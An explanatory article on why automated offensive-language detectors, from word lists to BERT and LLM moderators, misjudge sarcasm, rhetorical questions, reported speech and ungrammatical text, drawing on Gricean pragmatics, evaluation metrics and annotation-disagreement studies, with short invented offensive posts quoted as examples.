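# Why automated offensive-language detection fails on sarcasm, rhetorical questions, reported speech and ungrammatical text

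## How offensive-language detectors work and how they are scored

Offensive-language detection is the automatic labelling of text as offensive (insulting, hurtful or obscene) or not. Social networks, forums and game companies use it to hide posts, delete them or pass them to human moderators, since their users write far more than any staff could read. A detector may be a plain list of forbidden words, a statistical classifier that engineers have trained on labelled examples, or a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained on very large amounts of text that takes its instructions in ordinary words. Detectors usually catch swear words and slurs. They do worse when the offence, or its absence, depends on how the writer uses the words. Four invented posts show the difficulty:

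- Sarcasm: "Another genius post from Dave. This forum is so lucky to have him."
- Rhetorical question: "Has anyone from that country ever done an honest day's work?"
- Reported speech: "A man on the bus told my sister that immigrants are vermin. Nobody said a word."
- Ungrammatical text: "ur such an idoit lol go bak to skool"

The posts about Dave and about honest work are insults, but neither contains a rude word, so a detector that relies on vocabulary will probably miss them. Missing an offensive text is called a false negative. The author of the post about the bus is only describing abuse, but the post contains the hateful claim, and a detector that flags it produces a false positive. Ungrammatical text can cause either error. A filter that searches for "idiot" will not match "idoit", while friendly slang such as "u killed it, sick set" contains words that look violent or unpleasant.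 Researchers use the label "ungrammatical" for typing errors, slang, mixed languages and non-standard dialect. A dialect has its own grammar, so text with this label does not necessarily contain a mistake.

### Offensive language, hate speech and implicit offence

Offensive language is a broad category. *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection* (Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand, 2025) gives the common definition, which is "hurtful, derogatory or obscene" utterances that one person makes to another. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly wider definition for OLID, its dataset of 14,100 English tweets, which counts any insult or threat, "veiled or direct", and any profanity. A tweet with swearing about a bad experience is therefore offensive in OLID even if it insults nobody.

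Hate speech is narrower, covering only attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are". International human rights law has no universal definition, and platforms write their own. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions. It also allows users to repeat slurs or someone else's words to condemn or report them, as long as the intention is clear, but Meta may remove the post if it isn't. The post about the bus should stay up under that rule, provided the detector can recognise what its author is doing.

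In practice, much offensive language is not hate speech. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They paid workers to sort about 25,000 of these tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%. Some harmless tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase included words like "charlie" and "bird".

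Other research teams define hate speech differently. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Abuse* that some messages labelled hate speech in one dataset are only derogatory or offensive under the guidelines of two others. A detector's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

Waseem and colleagues also separate explicit from implicit abuse, a distinction that matters more for the four constructions. Explicit abuse has a clear potential to be abusive, typically because it contains a slur. Implicit abuse is not immediately apparent because the writer uses ambiguous terms or sarcasm, or avoids swear words. One of their examples, a reply to a beauty contestant's poor answer, calls somebody's intelligence "so breathtaking", which looks kind out of context. Jaremko and colleagues give a rhetorical question as an example of implicit abuse: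 "Have Muslims ever made a contribution to our society?"

However, a post can be explicit without being offensive. Waseem and colleagues observe that people also use abusive terms colloquially, and that victims of abuse use them too. The post about the bus, for example, has explicit wording but no offensive intent.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

The oldest detectors are word lists, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) likens to a digital "find and replace" tool. The software splits a post into words, looks each one up and flags the post if it finds a match. Word lists are still used on the chat service Discord, where the people who run a community can choose ready-made lists or write their own. The method needs little computing power, and anyone can see why it flagged a post. It suits explicit abuse, although Waseem and colleagues warn against judging a post only by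 whether it contains a certain word. A list containing "idiot" and "vermin" would get all four invented posts wrong, because it would flag the sister's story and pass the other three.

A trained classifier replaces the hand-written list with weights calculated from examples. Engineers collect posts, have people label them, and convert each post into numbers. Davidson and colleagues used the frequencies of single words, pairs and triples, along with parts of speech, a readability score and a measure of positive or negative sentiment. Their final model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

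p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the human labels as closely as possible. If "vermin" occurs mostly in posts that people labelled hateful, it gets a high weight and raises the probability for every later post that contains it, including the one about the bus. Unlike in a word list, other words can bring the total back down. Even so, Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier mislabelled almost 40% of the hate speech. Most of the hateful tweets it labelled harmless contained no slurs or curses.

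Later classifiers took more account of word order and context. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word in a way that depends on the words around it. Engineers can adapt it to a task by training it further on labelled posts (fine-tuning). Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) report in *OffensEval 2023* that seven of the ten best teams in a 2019 contest on the OLID data used BERT.

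The system still learned the rules indirectly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it learns only from examples that people labelled under that policy. A platform that decides to permit quoted slurs must therefore gather new labels and retrain its classifier.

The best-known service of this type is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores comments for toxicity and gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning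 to LLMs as Perspective API closes.

An LLM can take the written policy as input along with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta. The input combines an instruction, the policy and the post. The model then generates its reasoning, a label (violation or not) and a probability for that label. Engineers compare the probability with a threshold they set beforehand using a separate batch of labelled posts, based on which errors they most want to avoid.

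The policy can be short. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reproduces one with three categories: hate speech for attacks on a protected group, offensive speech for profanity and insults that do not attack such a group, and normal speech for the rest. Some researchers supply no policy. Jaremko and colleagues asked LLMs whether a sentence was, for example, "hateful" or "insulting", and allowed only yes or no answers.

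A model's written reasoning often states the conclusion before the model produces its label. The label's probability is then close to 0 or 1, leaving few intermediate cases for a threshold to separate. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaging the results.

Systems also differ in what they return. Among those that Chance and Chang tested, Llama Guard 3 labels text safe or unsafe and gives a hazard category, OpenAI's moderation model gives a score for each category, and ShieldGemma gives a probability of violation. Chance and Chang chose cutoffs of 0.5 for ShieldGemma's probability and 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score. Changing these cutoffs changes which posts count as offensive.

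Trained classifiers are still useful alongside LLMs. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform its policy-reading model, which was also too slow and costly to run on every post. The company therefore used small classifiers to choose which posts the slower model should check. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested a newer design that combines features of both. These models accept rules and past decisions in plain language but return a choice or a probability without writing out any reasoning.

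With all these methods, the detector usually receives only one post. The sentences that Jaremko and colleagues used came without context, and Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, criticizes widely used test sets, including OLID, for the same reason. The sample prompt from Liu and colleagues, however, includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. A 2021 contest that Zampieri and colleagues describe used English and Hindi posts that look harmless alone but may be hateful in their thread, and the winning team joined the conversation to the post before classifying it. Without such additions, the input lacks the contestant's poor answer, which is the best clue that the praise was sarcastic.

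### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Researchers score a detector by running it on posts that people have already labelled and counting the four possible outcomes. Suppose two detectors, A and B, each label the same 100 posts, of which 20 are offensive and 80 are harmless.

| | Calculation | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): offensive, flagged | count | 12 | 18 |
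| False negatives (FN): offensive, missed | count | 8 | 2 |
| False positives (FP): harmless, flagged | count | 2 | 8 |
| True negatives (TN): harmless, passed | count | 78 | 72 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.025 | 0.10 |
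| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the detector labelled correctly. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were offensive, and recall is the share of offensive posts that the detector flagged. F1 combines precision and recall and is low whenever either is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of offensive posts missed.

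Both detectors are right 90 times out of 100, but A misses eight insults and wrongly flags two harmless posts, while B misses two insults and wrongly flags eight posts. Often two such detectors differ only in their threshold, and raising B's would make it behave more like A.

Real systems differ in the same way. Muminovic tested several LLMs on 5,080 YouTube comments. Two of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026. Their accuracy was similar, at 0.897 for Gemini and 0.910 for Claude, but Gemini wrongly flagged 354 harmless comments and missed 167 harmful ones, whereas Claude wrongly flagged 83 and missed 373. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a forum's moderators. They would prefer Claude's errors if they worried more about silencing members, and Gemini's if they worried more about bullying.

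Accuracy also overstates how well a detector works when most posts are inoffensive. In OLID's test set, 620 of the 860 tweets are inoffensive, so a program that labels every tweet inoffensive is right 72% of the time. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. That program's F1 is 0.84 for the inoffensive tweets and 0 for the offensive ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.42. The best classifier that Zampieri and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 0.80.

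Precision depends heavily on how common offensive posts are. Zampieri and colleagues kept the offensive share of their data near 30%, because most of Twitter is harmless. If detector B, with its rates unchanged, ran on 10,000 posts of which only 100 were offensive, it would catch 90 of them and also flag 990 harmless posts. About one flag in twelve would be correct.

A single overall score can also hide a complete failure on one construction. If five of the 100 posts were sarcastic insults and a detector missed every one, its accuracy could still be 0.95. Scoring each construction separately reveals such failures. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian benchmark, reports that a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 (2024) had an F1 of 84 on a scale of 0 to 100 for explicit hate, but only 4 for hate expressed through sarcasm or figurative language.

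### Where the "correct" label comes from

All these measures count the human label as correct, and that label is usually decided by a vote. For OLID, two people labelled each tweet. If they disagreed, a third labelled it too and the majority decided. The first two agreed about 60% of the time, though this understates their agreement about offensiveness, because they also had to agree on whether the offence had a target and what kind of target it was. Davidson and colleagues used at least three people per tweet and left out tweets where no label won a majority, which removed some of the hardest cases from the test. Muminovic's two reviewers instead discussed each disagreement until they settled it.

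A majority vote doesn't record how many annotators disagreed. A tweet that two of three people found hateful gets the same label as one that all three found hateful, and a detector whose output matches the third person's judgment is scored as wrong. In the Hatebase sample, a majority of coders found hate speech in 5% of tweets, but the coders were unanimous on only 1.3%, so roughly three-quarters of the tweets labeled hate speech had at least one dissenter.

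The outvoted coder may well have been right in some cases. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet in which someone asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name "Redskins". Most coders had labelled it hate speech, and the researchers thought they had probably skimmed it and picked out the slur. A detector that correctly recognised the tweet as a protest against racism would have been marked wrong.

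## Linguistic theory of the four constructions

The coders who mislabelled the "Redskins" tweet probably understood its words but missed its purpose. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies this gap between what a sentence means and why someone says it. Much of it goes back to lectures the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, which the hearer has to work out. In his opening example, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, so A has to infer the suggestion that he might steal by reasoning about why B would mention it.

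Hearers can reason like this because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Grice broke this assumption down into maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that they can't be trying to deceive anyone. Grice calls this flouting, and the hearer responds by looking for a further message that would make the remark cooperative.

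Several of Grice's examples are insults that contain no rude words, so a filter that relies on a word list would miss them. In one, a tutor's reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance, and the reader concludes that he is no good at philosophy. In another, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home", and the reader concludes that she sang horribly.

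### Sarcasm

Grice's account of irony, of which sarcasm is the mocking kind, rests on the maxim against saying what one believes to be false. In his example, X has betrayed a secret of A's to a business rival, and A says to people who know this, "X is a fine friend." The audience can see that A doesn't believe this, and A knows they can. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean some related proposition, most obviously its negation, that X is not a fine friend. This reasoning works only for people who know about the betrayal. Anyone who had only the sentence would take it for a compliment, and a detector that receives a single post has the same problem.

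On this account, "Another genius post from Dave" means only that Dave's post is not a work of genius, which is a weak insult because it is true of nearly every post. Sarcastic remarks that aren't statements are also a problem for the account. Camp, in *Sarcasm in Conversational Action*, gives the example "How old did you say you were?", which is a question and so can't be false. Camp keeps the idea of inversion but takes a broader view of meaning, so that different kinds of sarcasm invert different aspects of it. In Dave's case, inverting the writer's evaluation would turn admiration into contempt, which is surely closer to what the writer meant.

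Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, gave up inversion altogether. In their echoic account, an ironic speaker mentions a thought that someone else has or might have, and conveys an attitude of rejection without stating it. The person who posted about Dave would be echoing a high opinion of Dave, perhaps Dave's own, and the insult would lie in the scorn for that opinion.

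The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered a rival explanation, the pretence account, in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). They argued that an ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person addressing an uninitiated audience. The real audience is meant to see through the pretence and so discover what the speaker thinks of such a person, of anyone who would believe them, and of the remark itself. On this account, the writer of the post about Dave is pretending to be a gushing fan. A detector that labels the post as praise makes the same mistake as the uninitiated audience, which takes the pretence as sincere.

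The accounts differ over what a reader has to recognise. For Grice, the reader must recognise that the writer cannot believe the praise. The echoic account requires an opinion to echo, so an earlier comment in which Dave told the forum how lucky it was to have him would be excellent evidence. The pretence account needs no such comment, since the writer can invent the gushing fan, but the reader must notice that the voice is a role. The echoic and pretence accounts are hard to tell apart in many cases. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some theorists have considered them indistinguishable and that others have combined them, as Popa-Wyatt (2014) did later. The dispute matters somewhat in practice because it bears on which parts of a thread a detector should receive. Under all three accounts, though, the same words could be sincere praise.

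### Rhetorical questions

According to *Interpreting interrogatives as rhetorical questions* (Han, 2002), a rhetorical question has the force of an assertion rather than a request for information, and the assertion has the opposite polarity to the question. "Did I tell you that writing a dissertation was easy?" asserts that the speaker did not say so, while the same question beginning with "Didn't I" asserts that the speaker did. By the same rule, "Has anyone from that country ever done an honest day's work?" asserts that nobody has.

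Caponigro and Sprouse (2007), in *Rhetorical Questions as Questions*, explain the assertion differently. They argue that rhetorical questions mean the same as ordinary ones, citing as evidence that people can answer both, with the same range of answers. A question is rhetorical if the speaker and the addressee both already know the answer, and ordinary if they don't. Caponigro and Sprouse model this with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's notion of common ground, roughly the information that people in a conversation treat as shared.

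This explains how a writer can assert an answer by asking a question, without stating the answer. If everyone already knows the answer, the writer must be asking to bring it to mind rather than to find out. The question about an honest day's work is slightly unusual because its supposed answer is false and many readers would reject it. The writer treats a prejudice as common ground, which arguably makes the post more offensive because it invites every reader to join in.

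In Han's analysis of rhetorical questions, a question word like "who" or "when" becomes a negative, so that "who" means "nobody". Kiss and Lo (2021) object that this leaves out rhetorical questions with a positive answer and doesn't explain why people can answer rhetorical questions at all. Suppose someone on an anti-immigrant forum writes, "And who do you think is selling drugs outside the school?" Regular readers will supply the answer, although the post never names the group it attacks. A program that converted every rhetorical question into a negative statement would miss the attack, because it would produce the harmless statement "nobody is selling drugs outside the school".

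Some wordings show that a question is rhetorical. "When did Dave help us?" can be sincere or rhetorical, but "When did Dave lift a finger to help us?" can only be rhetorical. The word "ever" is a much weaker clue, because people also use it in sincere questions. Often the wording gives no clue. "What have Muslims contributed to our society?" could be the title of a school history project or a sneering comment under a news story about a new mosque.

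### Reported speech

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *Echoic Use*, a reference entry on the term from Sperber and Wilson's theory, illustrates this with two sentences containing "bank". One uses the word to say where a man called Ian is going, and the other refers to the word itself. Similarly, "The barn is full of vermin" uses "vermin", while "'Vermin' comes from Latin" mentions it. A detector that only counts words treats these sentences alike.

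Direct quotation extends mention to whole sentences. If the post about the bus had read *The man said, "Immigrants are vermin"*, its author would have displayed the man's words without asserting them. The author instead used indirect speech, writing that a man "told my sister that immigrants are vermin". This reports the content of the remark in the author's own sentence, so readers can't be certain that "vermin" was the man's word. The doubt is greater in "He told my sister that the vermin next door had moved out", where the insult may well be the reporter's.

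A reporter can quote a remark exactly and still endorse it. If the last sentence of the bus post, "Nobody said a word", were changed to "Finally, someone said it", the complaint about racism would become racist, although the reported claim would be the same. If the reporter adds no comment, readers use Grice's maxim of relevance to work out why the reporter quoted the remark. They will infer that the reporter disapproves of it on a page that documents harassment, and approves of it on an anti-immigrant page.

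Slurs are a special case because many people find them offensive even in quotation marks. A platform therefore has to decide whether its policy should treat quoted slurs as offensive.

If the echoic account is right, sarcasm closely resembles reported speech. The sarcastic writer also presents someone else's thought, but without quotation marks or a phrase like "he said". Readers must notice that the thought is someone else's and that the writer rejects it.

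### Speech acts

The philosophers of language J. L. Austin and John Searle used the term "speech act" for what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, promising or insulting. In sarcasm, rhetorical questions and reported speech, the wording suggests one act but the writer performs another.

| Post | Act that the wording suggests | Act that the writer performs |
|---|---|---|
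| "Another genius post from Dave…" | Praising Dave | Insulting Dave |
| "Has anyone from that country ever…?" | Asking for information | Asserting that nobody has |
| "…told my sister that immigrants are vermin…" | Asserting that immigrants are vermin | Reporting the remark and complaining about it |

Whether these posts are offensive depends on the right-hand column, and a detector trained on wording learns mostly about the middle one.

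It seems natural to give detectors information about speech acts. In *Automated Speech Act Classification in Offensive German Language Tweets*, Plakidis, Leitner and Rehm (2025) labelled each sentence in 600 German tweets with categories based on Searle's, chiefly assertives (stating how things are), directives (trying to get someone to do something), expressives (expressing feelings) and commissives (committing oneself to something). Expressives made up 26% of the sentences in explicitly offensive tweets, but only 16% in implicitly offensive ones and 14% in inoffensive ones. Assertives made up 29%, 42% and 38% respectively. Implicitly offensive tweets thus tended to look like plain statements, much as inoffensive ones did, though each of these groups had only 100 tweets.

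Adding the labels to an offensive-language classifier didn't help. Its F1 was 68.0% without them and 65.3% with them, but the dataset was small, so Plakidis and colleagues plan to repeat the test. The labels may also have followed the tweets' wording too closely. The scheme counts most questions as requests, and the team thinks the question mark was probably the best clue to that category. In one tweet, the writer asks whether people shouldn't tar and feather "the bandits" and chase them out of their offices in Berlin and Brussels. The annotation calls this a request, which does little to distinguish it from a harmless question such as asking for directions.

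The mismatch between wording and act also suits people who want to insult others without consequences. *Somewhere along your pedigree, a bitch got over the wall!* (Despot, Ostroški Anić and Veale, 2023) describes implicitly offensive language as "plausibly deniable". If a moderator challenged them, the three writers could reply that they were praising Dave, only asking, or only repeating what someone said. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* argues that indirect speech gives considerable but incomplete protection of this kind. Other people can still hold a speaker to a message if every reasonable interpretation of the utterance commits the speaker to it. Moderators could sensibly apply the same standard, although they often need the thread to know which interpretations are reasonable.

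### Ungrammatical text

The post "ur such an idoit lol go bak to skool" is an insult in both form and intent, and the only difficulty is recognizing the words.

*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) contrasts two models of communication. In the code model, a communicator encodes a message into a signal, and the audience decodes it. In the inferential model, which the paper traces to Grice, communication depends on the audience recognising the communicator's intention. Readers of a post have to do some of both. Sarcasm, rhetorical questions and reported speech are usually easy to decode, but the writer's intention is hard to infer, whereas ungrammatical text is hard to decode in the first place. Grice noted that a knowledge of English reveals something of what a speaker has said only if one assumes "standard English" and literal speech. Sarcasm breaks the assumption of literal speech,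 while writers who use slang, dialect or a second language break the assumption of standard English.

Readers decode each kind of ungrammatical text differently, however. A typing error such as "idoit" is a failed attempt at a standard form, and readers repair it by finding a similar word that fits. Some people misspell insults on purpose to get them past a filter, expecting human readers to make the same repair.

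Text in a dialect does not need correcting, and correcting it can change its meaning. In African American English, "he be late" means that he is habitually late, which "he is late" does not. A detector has to learn the dialect instead, and researchers have measured the bias against its speakers that can result when it doesn't. Text that mixes two languages requires knowledge of both. "Dave es un genio, what a payaso" calls Dave a genius in Spanish, and a reader has to know that *payaso* means "clown" to see that the praise is sarcastic.

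Annotation researchers group ungrammatical text with the other three constructions, but it needs a different remedy. Someone fluent in a dialect can usually understand a post without knowing anything about the writer. The exception is when a word may be friendly between members of a group but hostile from an outsider, because the reader then needs to know who is writing.

### The limit that missing context sets

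Suppose that a detector receives a text and nothing else, and that people might write this text in several contexts c. The probability that it is offensive is then

P(offensive | text) = Σ_c P(offensive | text, c) × P(c | text)

For each context, one multiplies the probability that the text is offensive in that context by the probability of the context given the text, and then adds up the results across contexts.

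Take the post about Dave, and let there be only two contexts: the writer is sarcastic, with probability 0.4, or sincere, with probability 0.6. Let the post be offensive with probability 0.9 if it is sarcastic, because a few sarcastic posts are jokes between friends. Let the probability be 0.1 if it is sincere, because a few sincere ones praise Dave for attacking somebody. Then

P(offensive | text) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

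The best guess from the text alone is "inoffensive", which is wrong for 420 of every 1,000 posts with this wording (42%).

| What the detector knows | Posts | Offensive | Best label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1,000 | 420 | Inoffensive | 420 |
| Text, and that the writer is sarcastic | 400 | 360 | Offensive | 40 |
| Text, and that the writer is sincere | 600 | 60 | Inoffensive | 60 |

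Knowing the context cuts the errors from 420 to 100. No detector that sees only the text can expect to make fewer than 420 errors, because all 1,000 inputs are identical. Moving the threshold to flag them all would catch every insult but also produce 580 false positives.

This penalty grows as the text becomes more ambiguous, and it is close to zero when the wording makes one reading nearly certain. If the chance of sarcasm were 0.1, the error rate from the text alone would be 18%, and if it were 0.5, the rate would be 50%. With the context known, the rate would be 10% in both cases.

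In the worked example, a word list that passes everything without a swear word makes the same 420 errors as a perfect text-only model. The perfect model is still more useful because it also gives a probability. A platform can respond to a score of 0.42 by fetching the thread or asking a human moderator, whereas a word list gives no warning that a post needs further checking.

People also need context to classify some sentences. Plakidis and colleagues put 150 of the 1,959 sentences they annotated in an "unsure" category, for sentences that nobody could classify without more context, such as a reply consisting only of "OK.....!". Their best classifier, a German version of BERT from 2020, had an F1 of 29% on this category and 91% on directives. They suggest that the category may have been poorly defined, or that it is hard for a classifier to predict whether a sentence has enough context around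 it without seeing that context.

The limit applies to judging what the writer actually did. A detector can exceed it on a benchmark if the annotators also saw only the text, because their labels are then guesses from the same evidence. The detector can match those guesses perfectly even when they are wrong about the writer.

Whether a better model could remove an error therefore depends on where the missing information is. Grice listed what a hearer relies on to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties are aware of all this. Training can supply the meanings of words, including misspelled, dialect and foreign ones, and much general knowledge. Better models should make fewer errors on "idoit" and *payaso*, on questions about lifting a finger, on reports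 that end "Finally, someone said it", and on sarcastic praise for something everyone knows was a disaster.

When the classification depends on a local fact, such as whether two users are friends, what kind of page a quotation appears on, or whether Dave's last post was any good, the platform has to send that information along with the post, because more training won't help. Still more context might fix some of the remaining 10% of errors. The rest would come from cases where people who know all the facts disagree about whether the post is offensive.

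## Annotation studies of where people and models disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) introduced MD-Agreement, a dataset of 10,753 English tweets that keeps all five annotators' votes on each tweet instead of only the majority label. Later teams have used it to check whether detectors fail on the same tweets that annotators disagree about, and how much of the difficulty comes from sarcasm, rhetorical questions, reported speech and ungrammatical text.

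### The MD-Agreement tweets

The tweets date from 2020 and concern Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five Americans, hired through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, marked each tweet as offensive or not offensive. To screen out careless workers, Leonardelli and colleagues included a test tweet in every batch of five, chosen from tweets that three linguists had all labelled the same way. They threw out a batch if the worker got its test tweet wrong, and all of a worker's labels if they matched the linguists' less than 70% of the time.

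The team also searched for difficult tweets. Five versions of a BERT classifier, each trained slightly differently, labelled 400,000 tweets. Human annotators then received equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers had been unanimous, split 4 to 1 and split 3 to 2. The annotators voted as follows.

| Human vote | Majority "not offensive" | Majority "offensive" | Share of dataset | Estimated share of the 400,000 |
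|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 3,669 | 866 | 42% | 69% |
| 4 to 1 | 2,043 | 1,113 | 29% | 19% |
| 3 to 2 | 1,673 | 1,389 | 28% | 12% |

MD-Agreement therefore has more than twice the natural share of tweets on which annotators split evenly, so a detector will score lower on it overall than on ordinary traffic.

Common benchmarks contain few tweets that closely divide annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues relabelled 1,173 tweets from OffensEval 2020, a contest in which most systems had scored above 0.90, and found that annotators split 3 to 2 on fewer than 10% of them. Across 81 of the contest's submissions, F1 averaged 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on the 4-to-1 tweets and 0.656 on the 3-to-2 tweets, so the high scores depended partly on how rarely people disagreed.

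A label decided by a 3-to-2 annotator vote still carries some information. BERT reached an F1 of 0.639 after training on 900 tweets with such labels, but only 0.505 after training on the same tweets with random labels.

The researchers found that rhetorical questions were very frequent among the evenly split tweets. One asked whether the police officer would have been as violent if George Floyd had been white. Other tweets referred to people or events in an earlier message that the annotators couldn't see, or expressed anger at nobody in particular.

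### Causes of disagreement

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli et al., 2023) developed these observations into a taxonomy of four causes of disagreement, each with subtypes. A linguist then applied it to 2,574 tweets on which the five annotators had not all agreed. The subtype counts below come from *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma et al., 2025) and cover 2,570 of these tweets, so they add up to slightly less than the totals.

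| Cause | Subtypes | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Personal bias 1,063; swearing 588; threats 45 | 996 | 703 | 1,699 |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm 162; reported speech 91; rhetorical question 87; analogy 86; word play 46; false assertion 30 | 302 | 201 | 503 |
| Missing information | No context 334; ungrammatical 18; incomplete 8 | 218 | 142 | 360 |
| Sloppy annotation | Clearly wrong label 12 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

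Sarcasm, reported speech, rhetorical questions and ungrammatical text together account for 358 tweets, or 14%, while personal bias accounts for 41%. The linguist knew nothing about the annotators and inferred bias from the subject of the tweet, for example when a tweet called Black Lives Matter a terrorist organization. A dataset about three divisive subjects was bound to contain many such tweets, and the four constructions would probably account for a larger share in a dataset about less divisive subjects, such as football or cooking.

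The categories are also rather uncertain. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.591. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.591 is moderate. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the table counts only the one the linguist listed first. A sarcastic tweet with a swear word could therefore appear under either heading.

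Sandri and colleagues then ran the best BERT classifier from the 2021 work on the contested tweets in its test set. They report micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every text gets one of two labels. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the accuracy of a program that always chooses the more common label for that subtype.

| Subtype | Tweets | Accuracy, all | On offensive tweets | On harmless tweets | Always the commoner label |
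|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 427 | 75.7% | 89.5% | 39.8% | 72.4% |
| Rhetorical question | 60 | 71.8% | 65.8% | 74.5% | 68.3% |
| Reported speech | 82 | 70.4% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Ungrammatical | 14 | 64.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% | 57.1% |
| Sarcasm | 97 | 63.7% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |

The classifier's overall accuracy was highest for swearing, but mostly because 72% of the contested tweets with swearing were offensive and the classifier flagged most tweets of this subtype. It wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. If offensive and harmless tweets count equally, accuracy is 65% for swearing, 62% for sarcasm and 70% for rhetorical questions.

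BERT did considerably worse on sarcasm than a program that never flags a sarcastic tweet. It did second best on rhetorical questions out of the twelve subtypes, which is surprising given how often annotators disagreed about them. The exact rank means little, because there were only 60 rhetorical questions and the standard deviation between training runs was four points. But BERT's results give no reason to think that rhetorical questions are unusually hard for a detector.

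### Twelve language models on the same tweets

Lu and colleagues gave all 10,753 tweets to twelve LLMs, most of them from 2024 and all far weaker than those of late 2026. Six were commercial: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other six, whose weights anyone can download, were small and large versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mixtral. The researchers gave the models a definition of offensive language, with "sarcastic or harmful humor" among the examples, and asked for a yes or no.

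Models were much less accurate when annotators disagreed. GPT-4o, the best model overall, matched the majority label on 93.96% of the unanimous tweets, 80.67% of the 4-to-1 tweets and 59.90% of the 3-to-2 tweets. Increasing model size also helped much less where annotators disagreed. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters beat the 8-billion version by 10.6 points of F1 on unanimous tweets and by 3.1 points on closely split ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that LLMs cannot resolve subjective cases and lack the nuanced reasoning people bring to them.

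The figures don't support this conclusion, because individual annotators also match the majority less often on these tweets. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, a randomly chosen one of the five agrees with the majority 60% of the time. If the split is four to one, they agree 80% of the time.

| Accuracy against the majority label | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.96% | 80.67% | 59.90% |
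| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.59% | 76.39% | 60.03% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.40% | 74.46% | 58.03% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.53% | 64.48% | 53.89% |
| One of the five annotators | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| A sixth annotator (rough estimate) | 86% | 71% | 57% |

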